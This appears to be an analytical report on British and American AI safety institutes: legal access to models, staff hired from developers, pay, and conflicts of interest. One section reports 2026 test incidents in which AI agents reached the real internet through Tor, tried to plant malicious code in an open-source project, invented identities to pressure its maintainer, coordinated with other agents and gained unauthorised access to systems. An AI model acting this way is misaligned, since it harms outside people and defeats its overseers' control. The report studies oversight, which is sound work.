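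The case for a right to test came up in the House of Commons on 20 May 2026. According to the record published by Westminster Brief, a minister defended the existing approach. The minister said that several regulations already applied to AI at the point of use, that the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, and that AISI's voluntary work added to these. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She added that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was calling for mandatory vetting.

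Dodds's example is a strong argument for regulation, but a weaker one for guaranteeing AISI's access. Even if AISI had been entitled to test Grok and had predicted the problem, the company could still have released the model. Only a power to block the release, or a penalty afterwards, would have made the difference. The committee of MPs that reported in November had a better argument for guaranteed access. Its warning about relying on voluntary cooperation came soon after AISI had missed Mythos 5.1.

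Opponents can reply that a legal right may produce less useful cooperation than goodwill does. OpenAI's months of work with AISI on safeguards in 2025 depended on willing engineers, and a court that ordered a company to hand over a model could hardly make its engineers helpful. Lawyers might also start to vet everything the engineers send. The British government now has another reason to stay on good terms with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new national biosecurity lab, twice what the government is putting in, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

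Informal collaboration and legal powers can coexist, which weakens this objection. Banks regularly talk informally with supervisors who have legal powers over them, and both sides know what happens if the talks fail. A British law could work the same way, leaving the present collaboration alone and applying only when a company refuses to cooperate.

The US center's experience suggests a different priority for a British bill. The center kept its voluntary agreements and early access throughout 2026, but it lost control over its leadership and the freedom to publish. A right to test models would have protected neither. Fixed terms for AISI's directors and a duty to publish its results would do more to prevent the same losses in Britain. The duty to publish would need exceptions for working jailbreaks and classified findings, and a minister who wanted to suppress a report would probably try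 to use them.

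## Staff hired from AI companies

A law could set the terms of AISI's directors but could not give their staff the skill to test models, so AISI and the US center had to hire people who already had it. Several of the best-known hires came from AI developers. If companies listen to an institute mainly because it employs their former colleagues, the institute in a sense depends on the industry it examines for its expertise.

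### Where the leaders worked before

Early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, described the people who had left industry to join it as one of the most exciting things about building the organisation. It singled out Jade Leung, from OpenAI, and announced that Geoffrey Irving would become research director. Irving had led research teams at DeepMind and OpenAI and had worked at Google Brain, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and that kind of job at a developer doesn't necessarily teach someone how to train a model.

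Paul Christiano, the US center's first head of AI safety, had worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4.

| Person | Post | Earlier work | Type of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | AISI research director, then chief scientist; left in 2026 | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind | Developer |
| Jade Leung | AISI chief technology officer, now vice-chair | OpenAI (governance) | Developer |
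| Pawan Mudigonda | AISI research director | Google DeepMind | Developer |
| Paul Christiano | First head of AI safety at the US center | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Developer, then nonprofit |
| Chris Summerfield | AISI research director | University of Oxford | University |
| Adam Beaumont | AISI interim director until 2026 | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Security services |
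| Henry de Zoete | AISI director | Adviser to the prime minister, technology investor | Government and business |
| Ian Hogarth | AISI chair | Technology investor | Business |
| JJ Allaire | Creator of Inspect | RStudio | Software |
| Chris Fall | Director of the US center, April to July 2026 | Energy Department, naval research, MITRE | Government science |

The categories are rough because short official biographies can leave out earlier or part-time work at a developer. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now names six leaders and describes two of them, Leung and Mudigonda, as coming from developers.

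There seems to be no public count of either institute's staff by previous employer. In February 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute reported two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, or about seven years each, but did not say where they had gained it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says the institute's staff of about 100 come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but gives no proportions. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the US center's staff only as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity.

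In the US, experience at a developer has also counted against a candidate. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post account that Burns had to leave because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

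Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting director in July, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The center's testing agreements with developers survived all these changes, so they did not depend on a leader whom the developers knew as a colleague.

### How AISI recruits

The British Civil Service must normally fill posts through fair and open competition. The law lets its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. AISI asked for help in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work within a week of applying.

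AISI and the Civil Service Commission devised a system of "Class Approvals", described in the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission sets conditions for a type of job, including technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI can then appoint people under those conditions without seeking approval for each appointment. AISI reports its appointments, and the commission publishes the senior ones. The commission has since extended the system to other organisations.

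One of these lists, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), covers 15 senior appointments at AISI, all temporary and for 24 months. It gives names and job titles but no past employers. Seven of the posts are for engineers or people who lead them, including four in software. The others include a head of testing and a chief information security officer. AISI was therefore using its special route partly to hire people who could build and protect systems, and it could find them at ordinary technology firms as well as at AI developers.

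AISI also pays technical staff more than a normal civil service salary. Its advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* lists a total of £145,000 for the top grade, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". According to another advertisement, *Research Director*, AISI was prepared to pay more for the most senior researchers. *Director AISI* offered between £100,000 and £162,500 for running the whole organisation, so a senior researcher can earn nearly as much as the director.

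AI developers pay far more than AISI. The Star reported that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". At the exchange rate that spring, a £145,000 salary was worth about $195,000, or about a tenth of a $2 million package.

People who accept such a cut presumably have other motives. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly, market forces push even well-meaning companies towards speed, and very few senior researchers worked close to policy. Before deciding, he asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

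The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. This helps it recruit from California, where many of the specialists live. But the usual security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can therefore start testing models long before AISI can show them secret intelligence. Not every post needs a clearance, so AISI can divide the work, but then the staff who know most about the models may know less than their colleagues about the threats.

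According to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*, AISI also takes people on secondment or as consultants, and the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make exchanges of experts possible. A secondment from a developer would create a greater conflict of interest than a permanent hire, because someone on loan expects to return to the company.

The best-known staff to leave have gone to nonprofits and think tanks. Irving co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, went to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host. Allaire founded Meridian Labs. These few examples don't show how many less prominent colleagues went to developers, which can offer a tester ten times the salary when a 24-month contract ends.

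### The argument from know-how

The case that the institutes' authority is borrowed needs three premises, of which critics usually state only the first two:

1. Good tests of frontier models require know-how that people gain by training such models.
2. An institute that trains no frontier model can get this know-how only by hiring from developers.
3. If an institute's authority depends on know-how from developers, that authority is borrowed from them.

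Only some testing tasks require experience in training models. The table lists the main skills the institutes use, with examples from AISI's work.

| Skill | Where people usually learn it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test software and building sandboxes | Software engineering | Inspect |
| Designing experiments and measuring uncertainty | Statistics, psychology, medicine | Studies of whether chatbots change political opinions |
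| Judging whether an answer would help to make a weapon | Chemistry, biology, intelligence work | Private question sets |
| Building realistic networks to attack | Cybersecurity | Zero Energy |
| Getting past safeguards | Security research, academic machine learning | Universal jailbreaks |
| Drawing out a model's best performance | Developers, or long practice with many models | Experiments with larger token budgets |
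| Judging the controls on a training run | Mostly developers | The October 2026 paper on developing frontier models |

Experience training frontier models is of little use for the first five skills. Inspect is the best example because it is probably AISI's most widely adopted product and its creator, Allaire, had made his name with software for statisticians. He told the UK AI Security Institute that he wanted to give governments, researchers and labs "a strong technical foundation" for testing models together. That required a good understanding of how researchers use software, which he had gained at RStudio. According to the institute, Apollo Research switched to Inspect for features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. These features are also products of software engineering.

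Breaking a model's safeguards also depends on skills that people can learn outside AI companies. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He was 25 when The Star described how his team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Nobody acquires national security knowledge by training a language model either, and AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use that knowledge in their tests.

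The case for hiring from AI companies is stronger for elicitation and strongest for supervising training. Someone who has run reinforcement learning on a large model will have seen it exploit a badly designed reward, and may recognise the same behaviour in a test. They will also know which of a developer's proposed controls engineers would quietly switch off to meet a deadline. AISI would find it hard to judge such controls without these staff.

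Some of the expertise of staff hired from AI companies depends on access they had there. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay on his departure, Irving wrote that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to a frontier model's internals. Researchers who leave a developer give up both, and their knowledge of its methods goes out of date. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, more than two years before AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview.

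It is unclear how much the AI Security Institute (AISI) learns about current methods from the companies themselves. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details.

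Institutes can acquire the know-how by testing models as well as by hiring. Hiring was the fastest way in 2023, when AISI had to start testing within months, but its staff have since also learned by testing more than 30 models from competing companies. A developer's researchers have inside knowledge of their own models, but they rarely get to test a rival's unreleased model with its filters off. AISI's staff can notice, for example, that one company's models cheat more often than another's. They can also retrain open-weight models, as they did in an October 2026 study of whether filtering the training data of biological models is a lasting safeguard.

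The last premise depends on what "borrowed" means. A developer can take back its model, as a lender can ask for a loan back, but it cannot take back what a former employee has learned. Similarly, an accident investigator who once flew for an airline does not need its permission to use the skills it paid for. A developer can still offer the former employee a job, and the tenfold difference in pay makes this a real weakness for an institute, even if every developer keeps cooperating.

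The argument therefore does not explain the institutes' expertise in general, but a narrower version holds. As AISI moves from testing finished models to advising on how companies train them, it will need more people with recent experience at a developer and will have to keep replacing them as their knowledge becomes outdated.

Irving's view changed in the opposite direction from the critics'. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He wrote this while he was recruiting for AISI and about to start an independent research group, so he had reasons to stress what outsiders can do. But he had also worked both inside and outside a developer, as few people in this debate have.

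### Agents that attacked real people

AISI's competence came into question in the summer of 2026. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to covertly add malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

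The UK AI Security Institute published its account a week after the discovery. It had run one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because of alert people rather than technical barriers.

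AISI acknowledged its own mistakes. It had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agent wrongly concluded that there was no solution within the rules. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training.

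These are mostly failures of security engineering and management. Someone who had trained a frontier model might have expected such persistence from Mythos 5 sooner, but a good security engineer could have recommended closer monitoring without knowing how the model was trained. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, made much the same point when he told Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, that detecting an incident after the fact will not be enough.

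AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its controls and monitoring. It reported on 1 October that the National Cyber Security Centre had supported this work, so at least some of the expertise came from another government body.

AISI and Anthropic then investigated why the model had behaved as it did. On 23 October they published separate studies, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By publishing its own study, AISI did not leave Anthropic alone to explain a failure in which both had a part.

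Developers had similar incidents, although they had trained the models themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

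Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI noticed its incident within three days, but it had far fewer transcripts to watch, and its agent happened to use a network that set off an alert.

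Private evaluators have had the same problem. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that agents probed the group's website and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. This happened in October 2026, two months after AISI published its lessons.

Experience training frontier models was evidently not enough to make testing them safe. AISI might have avoided some of its mistakes with more of that experience. But if lacking it had been the main cause of those mistakes, the developers should have done noticeably better than AISI, and there is little sign that they did.

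### Do former company staff bring company assumptions?

The incident gives some support to a different criticism. AISI pointed out that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations. Evaluators and developers who took this risk may have relied on the same untested assumption about how well-trained models behave. But they may have reached that assumption independently, since earlier models had given them little reason to worry.

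Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. Evaluators and company employees often know each other socially and think alike about the nature of AI risk. Drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, they warn that this could lead to an ideological "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

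A former OpenAI employee might never think to run certain tests, which is a greater worry than falsified scores. A team whose members all learned to fear biological weapons and runaway agents may design excellent tests for both but overlook how a model treats job applicants. Irving described a similar problem inside companies, where he thought groupthink and culture kept safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies.

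AISI's published results are good evidence against simple favouritism. AISI reported that OpenAI's Astra attacked outside targets more often than its predecessor and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The results are weaker evidence against shared blind spots, because they can't include tests that nobody thought to run. Former company staff are not responsible for every gap, however. Ministers, for instance, removed bias from AISI's list of subjects in 2025.

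Defenders of the institutes can reply that few other people are able to judge the tests, which is a good answer for training controls but a poor one for most other skills in the table above. A biologist with no ties to a developer can say whether a question about pathogens is realistic, and a statistician can say whether the sample is large enough. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include interviewers, experts in the setting where people will use the system and, where relevant, members of the affected community. AISI already employs psychologists and security specialists, so its staff is less uniform than the criticism suggests, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without figures on past employers.

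Financial ties are easier to deal with. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors hold no direct stake in the companies they assess, and acknowledges that many experts on frontier AI own shares in those companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British effort. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion. Even a small stake could have come to matter more to its owner than years of salary at AISI.

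Kalkar and colleagues support a rule that would bar evaluators from work on any company in which they or their immediate family own shares. AISI could follow it fairly easily because it has more than 100 technical staff and can usually assign someone else. The US center has a much smaller staff and would find it harder. The White House's reported treatment of Burns went much further, because it disqualified someone for a past job. Applied consistently, that approach would remove a conflict of interest but also exclude many people with relevant experience.

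Staff members' future jobs may create a greater conflict of interest than their past ones. A tester on a 24-month contract knows roughly when they will need new work, and the developers are among the most likely employers. The tester may hesitate to embarrass a company they hope to join, although a reputation for finding serious flaws could also get them hired. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce the temptation to go easy on it, but would make AISI's jobs less attractive to people who already accept much lower pay to work there.

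Another approach is to test the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive a planted case among their ordinary work without knowing which one it is. An institute could give its evaluators a model secretly trained to hide an ability and see whether they found the ability. AISI has used a similar game to compare methods of detecting sandbagging. The score would depend on what the evaluators found, regardless of their previous employer, and an outside team could prepare the planted cases with open-weight models, without a developer's help.
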